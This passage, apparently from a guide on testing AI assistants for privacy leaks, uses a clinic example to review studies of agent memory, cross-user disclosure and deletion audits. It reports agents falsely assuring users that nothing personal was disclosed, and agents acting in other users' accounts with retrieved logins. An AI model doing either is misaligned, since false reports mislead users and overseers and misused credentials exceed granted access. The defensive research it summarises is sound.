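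The agents picked the revealing option in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. Control agents, which went straight to the second site without learning the private fact, chose the neutral option 87.2% of the time, compared with 31.2% for agents that had read the fact. Reading the fact therefore changed what the agents did, and the result isn't due to a general tendency to pick specific options.

Some of the first tasks didn't require the private fact in the answer. An agent could work out membership fees, for instance, without naming the union. In those sessions, the agents still wrote the fact in their running notes 25.5% of the time, and when they did, they leaked it 84.8% of the time. So in about 22% of these sessions, an agent noted a fact that its answer didn't need and then revealed it. The first rate is close to the 0.2 in the worked example, but the second is more than forty times the example's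 0.02.

Putting 84.8% into the clinic's formula would be a mistake, because each test was one continuous session with no long-term memory, and the second site always offered an option that matched the secret. The secret was also on a page that the agent had to open for its first task, so Shahriar and colleagues did not test over-collection in the strict sense.

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) found that material an agent read during background activity could pass into long-term memory through routine saving, without anyone asking the agent to save it, and then affect a new session. The experiment studied misleading content, so it shows that this route exists but doesn't measure how often personal data takes it.

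Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) surveyed the field in *Agents That Know Too Much* and found no benchmark that tests an agent across databases, tools and memory under one privacy policy. Until someone publishes one, an organisation that wants to test the complete path has to build its own.

### A longer test for the clinic

The test should use the live assistant's settings, especially those that control who shares a memory store. If the sandbox gives each test user a private store but the real nurse and receptionist share one, the test again cannot show data reaching the wrong person.

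1. Create several dozen realistic patient records. Put a canary, a unique made-up value, in every field that the tasks won't need. For an address, this could be a street name that appears nowhere else. It should look ordinary, since Guo and colleagues found that agents guard obvious secrets better. Give some patients similar names.
2. List the users, such as a nurse, a receptionist and a billing clerk, and the fields that each task requires.
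3. Have the nurse ask for a blood pressure reading, and let the assistant query the database itself. Record what the database returns. Close the session in the normal way and wait for the memory writer to finish.
4. Change the canaries in the database, as if the patients had moved house.
5. Continue with ordinary work by all the users, without resetting the memory. Save a copy of the memory after 0, 10, 50 and 200 further tasks.
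6. Load each copy and run the same set of unrelated tasks on it, with saving switched off. None of the tasks should ask for a canary. Choose some at random from the clinic's normal work and others because they are close to the stored subject, such as planning a route, and report the two groups separately.
7. Run the same tasks with memory switched off and everything else unchanged.
8. Search for the canaries in the tool results, the memory stores, the text that the software retrieved, the answers, the inputs to tools, any files the assistant wrote, the traces, and whatever vendor logs the clinic can open.

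The new address in step 4 lets the tester distinguish a stored copy of Maria's record from a fresh lookup, since the assistant can still query the database during a later task. If the receptionist sees the old street, it came from a stored copy, whereas the new street means the assistant has over-collected a second time. If the old address appears in the run without memory, it must have come from somewhere other than long-term memory, perhaps a conversation history that the tester forgot to clear.

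Turning off saving in step 6 keeps the test questions from changing the memory they are meant to measure. But it also hides one way the risk can grow, which is that the memory writer can save a reply in which the assistant discloses an address. A few runs should therefore leave saving on throughout.

Searching for exact values will miss some disclosures. In an example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, an assistant had two authorised emails giving severance pay of £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. A summary turned these into a range for European staff, and the assistant then told a third employee to expect £20,000. Searching that reply for either original figure would find nothing. Besides reading a sample by hand, as in the inventory of stores, the clinic can add canaries that survive rewording, such as a patient's three-legged greyhound.

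Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a software monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved notes before the model answers. It caught about 97% of violations on the medical data and 98% on the registrar's, but it also raised many false alarms. The labels came from the same overly strict judge, so the monitor is more useful for choosing which runs to read than for counting disclosures.

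The assistant's own account is poor evidence of whether it leaked private data. Shahriar and colleagues found that in 34.5% of the sessions in which agents leaked a private fact, the final message assured the user that nothing personal had been disclosed, although the other site's access log showed that it had. The clinic should therefore count revealing choices as well as words, such as booking a home visit through a form for one particular condition. The survey *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that protecting memory means controlling tool inputs and execution records as well as the memory store and the assistant's answers.

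The clinic should fix the number of runs before it starts. A run is one initial session plus everything that follows from it. Forty questions put to one saved memory count as one run, because the answers all depend on whether the memory writer saved a particular note. Adding several patients to one memory saves time, but their notes can merge, so the whole sequence still counts as one run. To rule out a disclosure rate above 1%, the clinic needs about 300 runs with no disclosures. Testing the stages separately, with notes from the clinic's own memory writer, will usually be the only practical way to look for much rarer disclosures.

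The clinic should count fetching, storing, retrieving and disclosing separately. Baek and colleagues' scoring rule applies here too. If the memory writer never saved a canary, the later tasks had nothing to disclose from long-term memory, so the clinic should record that stage as untested.

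## Checking what assistants store and later disclose

An assistant can disclose personal data to the wrong person even if only one person uses it. Suppose Maria Keller asks her assistant to explain some test results. A month later, she asks it to write to her landlord about a dripping tap, and the draft mentions her kidney disease. She may notice the sentence and delete it, but if the assistant can send email by itself, the landlord may receive the message before she has checked it.

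Some researchers have looked for this kind of resurfacing by running memory systems themselves, so they can read every stored note and every retrieved item. Others audit commercial assistants such as ChatGPT from outside, using only the memory page, the assistant's answers and any data users can export.

The personal data in all of these studies came from users' messages, real or invented, or from memories that researchers wrote. None of it came from an agent's tool calls, so the clinic can't use the storage rates to predict how often its assistant will save a surplus address from a database. A memory writer may treat a tool result differently from something a user says about herself. Users may also want an assistant to remember what they tell it, but Maria never told the clinic's assistant anything. The studies are more useful for the later steps, because software usually searches for stored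 facts the same way, whatever their source.

### Memories in unrelated answers

The letter about the tap is an example of cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one area of a user's life affects an answer about another area where it is irrelevant. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for this leakage with 200 invented cases. Each case has a request and an average of about 10 memories about the user. The software puts them all in the model's standing instructions, and a second model rates how badly irrelevant memories affected the answer. The researchers ran each request three times and counted the case as a failure if any answer failed.

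The median failure rate was 53%, and rates for individual models ranged from 4.0% to 91.0%. Another 100 cases tested how often a model failed to make full use of memories that the request needed.

| Model | Leaked an irrelevant memory (%) | Missed a useful memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 11.0 |
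| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4 | 86.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 91.0 | 12.0 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B leaked relatively little, but they also missed useful memories in more than half the cases, so they may simply have made little use of memory. Claude Opus 4.5's results are better evidence that a model can use memory selectively. Newer models have replaced the commercial ones in the table, so the range of results is more informative than the ranking.

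The 53% doesn't estimate how often an assistant leaks in everyday use, because a search program generated many variations of each scenario and favoured those that made three models fail. The researchers then tested the most effective variations on three more models. The threshold for failure was also low, since even an irrelevant remark that only the user reads can count. In *CIMemories*, by contrast, the assistant wrote messages to other people.

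The leaks seem to come from the memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues swapped memories at random between cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, depending on the model. If the judge had merely been flagging leaks that weren't there, the swap should have made much less difference.

Retrieving fewer memories reduced leakage but also left out many useful memories. The researchers let the software pass on only memories whose similarity to the request exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0% to 60% cut average leakage from 50% to zero, but the share of useful memories missed rose from 20% to 97%. Having another model choose the memories worked better. The share missed rose only from 19% to 27%, although leakage fell only from 50% to 31%.

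### Harmless records that reveal something together

PersistBench gives the model memories that are already written, and a reader could identify the private ones in advance. Yang and colleagues tested a harder case with MemJoin, their benchmark of 288 invented histories, which they also used to measure storage. In each history, no single session contains the sensitive fact.

In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment. In another session, she mentions the code she used to book it. Later she finds in a public directory that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. Each of these facts is harmless alone, but together they show that she will attend counselling at that clinic on that day. If she then asks for a packing list for the appointment, the assistant may mention the counselling, even though the list doesn't require it.

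The researchers used three language models to check that each history worked this way. All three had to rate each session insufficient on its own, and at least two had to infer the whole fact from the full history. None could infer it once the researchers broke one of the links between sessions.

An answer counted as a disclosure only if it connected the right person with the service, the place and the date. The researchers counted a case as disclosed if at least two of its three runs produced such an answer. They also tested the same answering model with the complete conversations instead of memories.

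| What the model received | Cases disclosed (%) | Cases disclosed with memory but not with full history | Answers disclosing, when all details reached the model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 13.9 | 15 | 14.4 |
| MemGPT | 11.1 | 13 | 10.8 |
| Mem0 | 9.4 | 9 | 14.1 |
| SimpleMem | 9.4 | 7 | 11.8 |
| MemoryBank | 8.7 | 11 | 10.8 |
| LangMem | 5.9 | 1 | 13.8 |
| Full history | 22.9 | – | 22.9 |

These results may mean that memory protects users. With each of the six memory systems, the model disclosed the secret less often than with the full history, by margins too large to put down to chance. This is partly because some systems lost details. LangMem had the lowest disclosure rate but also lost the most details, and when all three reached the model, its rate was close to A-Mem's. Lost details don't explain the whole difference, because even with all three, the model disclosed the secret less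 often than with the full history. Memory systems also split up and reword conversations, which probably makes the connection between the details harder to detect.

The results can also be read as evidence that memory itself causes some disclosures. A-Mem disclosed 40 cases, and the model did not disclose 15 of them when it had the full history. An auditor who tested only with complete conversations would have missed more than a third of A-Mem's disclosures.

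Both readings are right, but the first has stronger support. When the researchers gave the model all of A-Mem's notes instead of the few that its search returned, the number of disclosures rose only from 40 to 43, yet 39 cases switched between disclosed and not disclosed. The 15 cases don't show that memory makes disclosure more likely overall, but they are a good reason to test an assistant with the memory system it will use.

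The answering model is a serious limitation. Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, and it completed the user's task in only 13.5% to 20.1% of cases with the six memory systems, compared with 12.8% with no history. Few organisations would deploy an assistant that failed so often, and a more capable one might be better at leaving information out or at making the connection. Some of the failures were due to the disclosures themselves, because 84 of the 288 tasks counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal information.

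Yang and colleagues also tested the same memories with six other models, all small enough to run on an organisation's own hardware. Disclosure ranged from 0.7% to 20.1% across the combinations of model and memory system. Model size made no consistent difference, although the larger of two Gemma models generally disclosed less than the smaller one. The largest Qwen model disclosed more with step-by-step reasoning turned on. The researchers didn't test the leading commercial models.

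Another experiment also suggests that links between records matter. The researchers took names and reference numbers that appeared in several records and replaced them with a different label in each record, leaving the service, place and date in the text. Across 207 cases, disclosure fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT and from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem. A clinic that searches for sensitive words may therefore get the same result from two memory stores with very different risks. Its own long test should include at least one planted fact that staff can work out only by combining two separate records, such as a booking code and the list that explains it.

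A stronger privacy instruction again had mixed results. It reduced disclosure from 11.1% to 5.9% with MemGPT, but only from 13.9% to 13.2% with A-Mem. Having a second model check each answer before release cut both rates almost to zero. The second model also received a description of what the task allowed the answer to share, and a clinic would have to write that description itself.

### An audit of five commercial assistants

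An auditor usually can't open a commercial assistant's memory store to see whether a detail is missing or the assistant just isn't mentioning it. In June and July 2026, *FORGETMENOT* therefore planted known facts in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companionship app Replika.

The researchers invented two people, each with 83 personal attributes, such as a home address, a medical condition and a credit score. They opened free accounts in these people's names and used a program to type in conversations about everyday tasks, such as drafting an email or planning a budget. The invented users revealed their details but never asked the assistant to remember anything. Other conversations included pasted text that contained requests to remember something.

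Next, the researchers deleted the chat history but kept the saved memories. They then checked for each attribute by reading the memory page, asking a general question such as "What do you remember about me?", and asking about the attribute by name. They counted an attribute as stored if they found it by any of these methods.

| Assistant | On the memory page (%) | General question (%) | Questions by name (%) | Any method (%) |
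|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8 | 31.3 | 71.1 | 80.7 |
| Copilot | 0 | 18.1 | 34.9 | 39.8 |
| Gemini | 0 | 16.9 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| Claude | 25.3 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 31.3 |
| Replika | 38.6 | 42.2 | 48.2 | About 59 |

The figures in the column for questions by name are calculated from the published totals and the published gaps between methods. Replika's last figure is calculated from the average for all five assistants.

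The rate at which the four general assistants stored information without being asked to remember it ranged from 31.3% for Claude to 80.7% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT stored 91% of the health attributes and all of the financial ones. Claude also stored all the financial attributes, so a low overall rate doesn't mean that an assistant avoids storing sensitive information.

The totals show how much an auditor could extract from an assistant, not how reliably it answers. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about attributes by name, it gave the correct value in 35.0% of its answers. A user who asks once and gets nothing may get the fact by asking again another day.

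### Who decides what to save

Data from real accounts confirm that assistants mostly save memories without being asked. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed ChatGPT data that 80 people had obtained through their GDPR right of access. The data contained 2,050 memory entries, and users had explicitly asked for only 4% of them.

The researchers identified requests by searching the user's preceding message for phrases such as "remember" and "note that". The phrases they list are all in English, but 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed some requests. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched for phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings. Among 7,051 memory entries from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, they found requests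 for 4.64%. This is close to the first result, which suggests that language didn't greatly distort it.

Users may be happy to have a memory they didn't ask for. In documentation quoted by Dash and colleagues, OpenAI told users that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, but that it had been trained not to save sensitive information proactively. Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of participants. About 7% of all entries contained data in categories that the GDPR specially protects, such as health and religion.

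The reported 28% share of entries containing any personal data is probably too low as a legal matter, because a note attached to someone's account generally relates to that person even if it doesn't include a name. The labels are also approximate. GPT-4o assigned them, and in a sample of 100 entries its labels matched those of the human annotators 74% of the time on average.

### How health details enter memory

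Zaman and Hoque compared health information in 179,057 conversations with what ChatGPT saved. They describe ChatGPT saving passing complaints as lasting traits. For example, someone asks about a cough and a slight fever, and the saved entry says the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The assistant may still treat that as a current condition months later. The published examples replace identifying details with invented ones, and the study doesn't measure how often this happens.

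Their headline figure, that 41.11% of memory entries disclose health information, should be read with caution because almost two-thirds of those entries were in a category for age, gender or occupation given as background to a health question. The model that labelled the entries also gave 81.69% of them its lowest risk score, which it was instructed to use only for text with no personal health data. By that measure, no more than about 18% of entries disclosed anything about the user's health.

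More serious details were less common. About 1.9% of all entries concerned conditions that often carry stigma, such as mental illness or drug use, and 2.7% named a hospital, clinic or doctor. Some of these entries may concern a relative, because the labelling model was instructed to assume that any symptom was the user's own unless the user said otherwise.

High-risk medical details appeared in 3.62% of conversations and 3.63% of memory entries, so Zaman and Hoque's totals don't support their argument that memory disproportionately keeps such details. Symptoms made up 16.02% of the health disclosures in conversations and only 4.31% of those in memory. There is better evidence that a detail can lose its date and context when ChatGPT saves it, as Maria's address lost its warning.

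Both studies have become harder to repeat because they relied on individual memory entries in users' data exports. By September 2026, OpenAI had made a memory summary the default, and Zaman and Hoque could no longer find individual entries in an export. The older setting remains available, but an auditor who uses it is not testing what most new users have.

### What the memory page leaves out

For the accounts in *FORGETMENOT*, asking about attributes by name revealed an average of 21.2 percentage points more of them than reading the memory page did. Gemini and Copilot showed none of the attributes on a page, but each could produce roughly a third of them when asked. ChatGPT's answer to the general question contained fewer attributes than its memory page did.

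Direct questions were not enough either. Copilot denied knowing one user's date of birth when asked directly, then revealed it when prompted another way. The researchers tried giving assistants tasks that required an attribute, asking them urgently to complete a sentence, and inventing a scenario in which the user needed the answer. With the chat history deleted, assistants revealed the attribute in 24.5% of answers to tasks, about the same as the 23.8% for direct questions. Someone checking an assistant should therefore give it a task, such as filling in a form, as well as asking what it knows.

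*FORGETMENOT* attributes the gap to internal memory that users can't see. That is plausible but hard to confirm from outside. The assistant might instead have drawn on remnants of the deleted chats, or inferred one attribute from another, such as a country from a home address. Hidden memory and chat remnants would both mean that the company holds data the page doesn't show the user. If the assistant inferred the answer, deleting one more memory might not stop it from doing so again.

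### Pasted text containing "remember"

People often paste emails and notes into an assistant for a summary. Some of that text contains words such as "remember" or "save this" that were meant for a human reader. The researchers pasted such text about the invented users, then in the next message asked for a summary or a rewrite.

| Assistant | Stored after ordinary conversation (%) | Stored after pasted text (%) |
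|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7 | 84.3 |
| Copilot | 39.8 | 65.1 |
| Claude | 31.3 | 47.0 |
| Gemini | 33.7 | 44.6 |
| Replika | About 59 | About 47 |

The change was greatest for Copilot. Claude stored none of the users' identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, after ordinary conversation, but half of them after the pasted text. Gemini went from storing none of the attributes about distressing events, such as bankruptcy or divorce, to storing all of them.

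These differences can't be attributed to the word "remember" alone, because the ordinary conversations spread the facts over 10 to 14 exchanges, while the pasted text had them in one block. A fairer comparison would paste the same text with and without the word.

In agents, a tool result might have a similar effect. Medical notes often contain reminders. If Maria's record said "Remember: never give her address to callers", a memory writer that received the record might treat "Remember" as an instruction and save the address. *FORGETMENOT* didn't test tool results, but the clinic can easily test this with a made-up patient.

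### Emails that disclose stored facts

The most direct evidence that an assistant can pass remembered facts to outsiders comes from tests of Gemini's email tool. The researchers left all of Gemini's memory on after the pasted-text conversations, then had it send emails. They counted an attribute as leaked if it appeared in the received email but nowhere in the current session.

Gemini disclosed the attribute being tested in 31.9% of attempts. Over the whole test, 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once, including the user's home address, her mother's maiden name, and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. Only about 10% of the identifiers leaked, which fits the earlier finding that agents protect obvious secrets better than other personal facts.

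The experiment, which the study presents as a proof of concept, shows that a fact from an old conversation can reach a stranger's inbox. The study assumes that a malicious or careless prompt triggers the disclosure, so the 31.9% isn't the share of ordinary emails in which Gemini reveals something private.

The other four assistants didn't send emails on their own in the researchers' trials, so this part of the audit did not test them. If an update let one of them send email, its risk could change even if what it remembers stayed the same.

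Checking the email that arrived was safer than relying on Gemini's description of it, and the clinic can run the same test with a mailbox it controls. It should do so before staff use the email tool, because deleting a memory won't recall an email that has already been sent.

### What assistants still revealed after deletion

Finally, the researchers deleted the saved memories as well as the chat history, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table compares the answers to questions by name after they had deleted only the chat history and after they had deleted both.

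| Assistant | Ordinary conversation, before (%) | Ordinary conversation, after (%) | Pasted text, before (%) | Pasted text, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0 | 26.7 | 45.5 | 28.3 |
| Copilot | 24.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 1.9 |
| Replika | About 26 | 13.4 | About 21 | 17.8 |
| Gemini | 10.3 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| Claude | 10.1 | 0.6 | 19.4 | 5.0 |

Every assistant revealed something after deletion in at least one test. ChatGPT's answers still included a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis, the approval of a work visa and estrangement from a parent. An assistant is unlikely to guess this combination of facts, so it is good evidence that some data was still available to ChatGPT two days after the user deleted it.

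The percentages are less convincing than these examples. After deletion, Copilot's rate hardly changed for ordinary conversations but fell almost to zero for pasted text. A general fault in Copilot's deletion should have affected both. The test used only two invented people, so a deletion that failed or ran late on one account could explain the difference. Gemini's results are uncertain for another reason. Its option to delete all memories was unavailable, so the researchers followed the instructions for deleting its chat history instead.

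All the accounts were free. Companies can offer different memory features and retention periods to paying customers, so a clinic with a business contract could get better or worse results.

The 48-hour wait also limits what the test can establish. The researchers chose it to allow for delays that the companies acknowledge, but Anthropic, for example, gives itself up to 30 days to remove deleted chats. Finding data after 48 hours shows that the assistant could still use it, which most people would expect to stop when they press "delete", but doesn't prove that the company missed its deadline. Repeating the questions after the published deadline would test whether the company had met it.

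### The accounts that never had the data

The test would have been stronger if the researchers had also put the same questions to new accounts that had never received the users' details, but *FORGETMENOT* describes no such control. Instead, they chose unusual values and checked many of them with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to confirm that they were improbable text. This method works well for a passport number but is much less useful for marital status or alcohol use, which have only a few likely answers.

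Guessing could affect the storage figures more than the deletion figures. An assistant that always guesses among four equally likely values will be right 25% of the time, but its chance of being right at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. The researchers ran each experiment three times, so if one correct answer was enough to count an attribute as stored, lucky guesses could have inflated the total. Real assistants often say they don't know, which would reduce this effect.

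Identifiers, which are almost impossible to guess, appeared much less often after deletion than life events or locations. That could mean some answers were guesses, but the assistants had also stored fewer identifiers, so the pattern is inconclusive.

A control would have taken little extra work. If a new account gave the "right" answer 5% of the time, an auditor could subtract that from ChatGPT's 26.7% and attribute the remaining 22 or so percentage points to data it had kept. The researchers could also have compared each invented user's answers with the other user's details, which requires no new accounts and resembles how Pulipaka and colleagues swapped memories between cases. The match rate would show roughly how often an assistant gets such facts right by chance.

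## Preventing disclosure to other users

When several people share an assistant, it can reveal one person's data to another even if nobody attacks the system. The clinic has rules about who may open Maria Keller's record, but they may not cover the copies that the assistant's software makes. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GateMem* that most tests of agent memory assume a single user, which leaves shared assistants in hospitals, workplaces and households understudied.

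### Five routes from one user to another

- A pooled memory is one store that the software searches for everyone. The receptionist asks about Thursday's home visits, and the search returns a note from the nurse's session.
- A shared team agent has one set of files, logins and saved procedures. It may save a database query that it wrote for the nurse, with Maria's patient number still in it, and reuse the query for a colleague.
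- In a group conversation, the assistant can mention something it learned in private from one of the people present.
- A cache or session mix-up happens when software reuses a saved result, connection or workspace and gives one user what it prepared for another.
- A merged summary combines several people's records in one text, so a user who needs one of them receives them all.

### A cached result and two users

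The cache route is easy to overlook because it doesn't require long-term memory. Suppose the clinic's database hides Maria's address from front-desk accounts, and a developer has added a cache so that the assistant doesn't repeat slow queries. Unlike a prompt cache, this one holds readable database results. It labels each result with the patient number and the fields requested, but not the user who asked.

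1. At 9.40 the nurse asks for Maria's blood pressure, and the assistant requests all fields for patient 20817.
2. The database checks the nurse's account and returns the whole record, including 14 Alder Lane.
3. The cache saves the record under "patient 20817, all fields".
4. At 9.45 the receptionist asks for a slip with the time of Maria's next appointment. The assistant again requests all fields for patient 20817.
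5. The cache finds a match and returns the nurse's copy. The database never receives the request, so it can't remove the address.
6. The assistant writes the slip, with the address at the top.

The tianpan.co blog post *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026) describes this fault in caches whose labels don't identify the caller. It also warns that when workspaces are reused, one customer's temporary files may remain when the next customer's task starts. The post explains how these faults happen but doesn't measure how often they occur.

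Over-collection makes this mix-up more likely. If the assistant had requested only the blood pressure at 9.40 and only the appointment at 9.45, the two requests would not have matched. Adding the user's identity to the label fixes the fault even if the assistant keeps sending the asterisk.

### Faults in live services

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations. A bug in the open-source software that connected ChatGPT to its cache could leave one user's data on a shared connection, where another user's request could pick it up. OpenAI took the service offline and later said the bug might also have exposed payment details, such as billing addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

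In May 2025 Asana, which makes software for managing work, released an MCP server, a service for agents that let AI tools read customers' projects and tasks. In June it found a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to users in another, and it took the server offline. The bug may have affected about 1,000 customers.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a fault in a memory service that put agents into groups and gave each agent a trust level. An agent needed level 2 to read another group's memories, but a level 1 agent could read one if it supplied the memory's identifier, because the code checked only that the agent and the memory belonged to the same customer. After a fix on 31 May 2026, all 36 further attempts failed.

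These are ordinary software faults that any program with many users can have, and the remedies are also ordinary. The software must check who is making each request, including requests for a single item by its identifier, and must keep different users' connections and cached results separate.

### When memory software loses the owner

A correct check can still let data through if the memory software has recorded the wrong owner. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes such a fault in a system that extracts facts from users' messages. In its example, Alice writes that she is meeting Mallory at 3pm at the Whitebridge. The software extracts the appointment as a new memory but doesn't copy Alice's identity to it. The system treats a memory with no owner as shared, so every user can read about the meeting.

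The access check worked as its developers intended, since some shared memories are supposed to be readable by all. The fault was in the step that made the derived copy, which left out the detail that the access check relied on. The memory writer lost the warning on Maria's record in a similar way.

The developers caught the fault before it exposed any outside user's data, and fixed it with one line of code that copies the owner to each new fact. One of their tests would also suit the clinic. It processes messages from two users in the same batch, then checks that every extracted fact has the right owner. The test needs two users because a test with only one can't detect facts assigned to someone else.

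Memory search may also reveal something about another user without returning that user's text. Some designs rank an item higher each time a search retrieves it. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) argues that if two organisations share such a system, one's searches can affect the other's rankings, even when neither can read the other's memories. The paper proposes measuring this leak but doesn't report a rate, so the leak is a lower priority for the clinic than a missing owner.

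### Habits that spread between users

Shared memory can also cause harm without disclosing anyone's data. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one user's reasonable instructions led to wrong results for another. For example, one user might ask for the number of patients seen last year and explain that "last year" means the past 12 months. If another user uses the phrase to mean the previous calendar year, the agent may silently apply the first user's definition and give the wrong number.

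The researchers used two kinds of shared agent, both running on GPT-4o. One writes code to query hospital records from two datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU, and saves each question with its solution for later users. The other works in a simulated Slack workspace, where it can read every user's earlier conversations.

They wrote 34 conventions like the one about "last year", each sensible for the user who introduced it. They paired each convention with up to three tasks that the agent had completed correctly without the shared history, and ran each pair three times. A run counted as contaminated if the earlier user's convention changed the result.

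The researchers then had a language model rewrite each interaction before the software saved it. The rewrite was meant to keep the reusable content and drop personal conventions. If the model couldn't separate the two safely, the software saved nothing.

| Shared material | Contaminated runs (%) | With rewriting before saving (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital queries, MIMIC-III | 60 | 41 |
| Hospital queries, eICU | 71 | 33 |
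| Slack conversations | 57 | 6 |

These results show that an agent will readily apply one user's material to another user's task. They don't measure how often personal data leaks. They also don't measure how often shared agents go wrong in normal use, because the researchers chose conventions that would cause errors if the agent reused them. On eICU, 98% of the failures without rewriting were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers, so most users would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

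Rewriting worked much better on conversations because they contained only text. In the hospital agent's memory, the model removed the written explanation but left the convention in the saved code. Similarly, a filter might delete Maria's name from the description of a saved query but leave "patient 20817" in the query itself. The clinic could avoid this by saving queries with a blank in place of the patient number.

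### Using another person's account

An assistant that retrieves another user's login can reveal it or use it to change that user's account. Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Whose Credential Is It?*, using AppWorld, a set of simulated apps with 99 made-up users. They distinguished three events: another user's login reaches the model, the agent uses it, and the other user's account changes.

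The researchers put 763 past logins from all users into one pooled memory. With their main search settings, the five notes retrieved for a task included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps the task required. This rate ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 combinations of settings. Only giving each user a separate store reduced it to zero.

Yet agents rarely used these logins. An agent running on DeepSeek Flash acted in another person's account in 0 of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

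Misuse was much more common in a second test, in which the researchers replaced the user's login for one app with another person's and varied how the memory described that login. The table shows, for four of the seven models, the number of runs out of 35 in which the agent acted in the other person's account.

| How memory described the login | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.7 |
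|---|---|---|---|---|
| A record from "my previous sessions", with no owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 28 |
| The same record, with the owner's name in a tag at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| A sentence about an earlier session, with no owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| The same sentence, with the owner's name in it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that adding the owner's name reduces misuse, because nothing else in the note changed. Across all seven models and both sets of tasks, misuse fell from 92 of 305 runs to 1. A tag at the end of a record was much less reliable, and so was an added instruction to use a stored login only if it belonged to the current user. That instruction reduced misuse of unlabelled records from 31 runs to 13 for DeepSeek Flash, but only from 31 to 25 for Claude Sonnet 5.

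Naming the wrong owner in a stored record can be as bad as naming none. When the researchers used a field at the start of the line to label every login as the current user's, the two models used the other person's login in 32 and 30 of 35 runs. Memory software should therefore take the owner from the authenticated session rather than have a model guess. When a model tried to identify the owners of notes that didn't name one, it succeeded for 69% of them, but for none in which the username was a phone number.

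When the memory contained only the user's own logins, agents also completed three to five fewer tasks per model if the notes named the owner in a sentence.

Checking only whether the agent completed its task would have missed some of the harm. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check despite using another person's account. In one, it bought the right earbuds with somebody else's saved card.

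The low rate of misuse in ordinary searches is only mildly reassuring for the clinic, because an agent can disclose an address just by repeating it, whereas misusing a stolen password requires logging in with it. The study by So and colleagues didn't measure whether agents revealed the passwords they had retrieved.

### Separate stores and filters

Much of the protection against these routes depends on where the software checks who may see an item. The clinic could use any of the controls below, including an audience rule, which allows an item into a conversation only if everyone in that conversation was present when the software recorded the item.

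| Control | When it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate store for each user | Before the search | Colleagues can't find each other's useful notes |
| Owner filter on a shared store | During the search | It can't distinguish a user's private conversations from group ones |
| Owner's name in the note | When the model reads the note | It depends on the model's behaviour |
| Output filter | After the model has written its answer | The model and its logs already have the data |
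| Audience rule | Before the software builds the model's input | It depends on a correct record of who was present |

Lin and colleagues summarise *MemLeak*, an experiment in which Mudgal and colleagues compared three ownership checks using made-up users. The software leaked data because it searched a pooled memory and returned other people's entries. Each of the three checks stopped this: keeping separate stores, filtering by recorded owner, and checking who owned the retrieved text. The clinic can therefore stop the leak without a separate database for each user, though separate databases would still protect it if a developer forgot a filter.

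*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in MCP systems, says that Amazon's guidance likewise recommends either separate search indexes or filters that confine each search to one customer. At the clinic, a separate store for each user would keep the receptionist from seeing the nurse's notes, but it wouldn't separate notes about Maria from those about the nurse's other patients, because Maria isn't a user of the assistant. The clinic may need to separate memories by patient as well as by employee.

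A filter is more flexible if items can have different levels of access. *AIM* (2026) keeps everyone's memories in one index and marks each as public or private. Everyone can read a public memory, but only its owner can read a private one. Only the user who created a memory can change or delete it. With just two levels, the nurse can't share a note with the doctor without letting the receptionist read it too.

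Output filters cover every disclosure route, including a cache mix-up that bypasses memory. In the MemJoin tests, a second model that checked answers almost eliminated disclosure. But output filters act too late to keep surplus data out of the trace and the vendor's log, so they work best as a last check.

### How the audience rule works

An owner filter has trouble with group conversations. If the software labels an item only with the nurse's name, it can't tell whether she said it privately or in front of the receptionist. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes recording the item's whole audience, meaning everyone who was in the conversation. The software may use the item later only if:

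V ⊆ A

Here V is the set of people in the current conversation, and A is the item's recorded audience. The symbol ⊆ means that everyone in V must also be in A.

Suppose the software saved Maria's address during a private conversation with the nurse. The audience for that item is the nurse alone. In another conversation, the nurse and the receptionist agreed to move the flu clinic to Tuesday, so the audience for that item includes both of them.

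| Who is in the current conversation | Maria's address | Flu clinic on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
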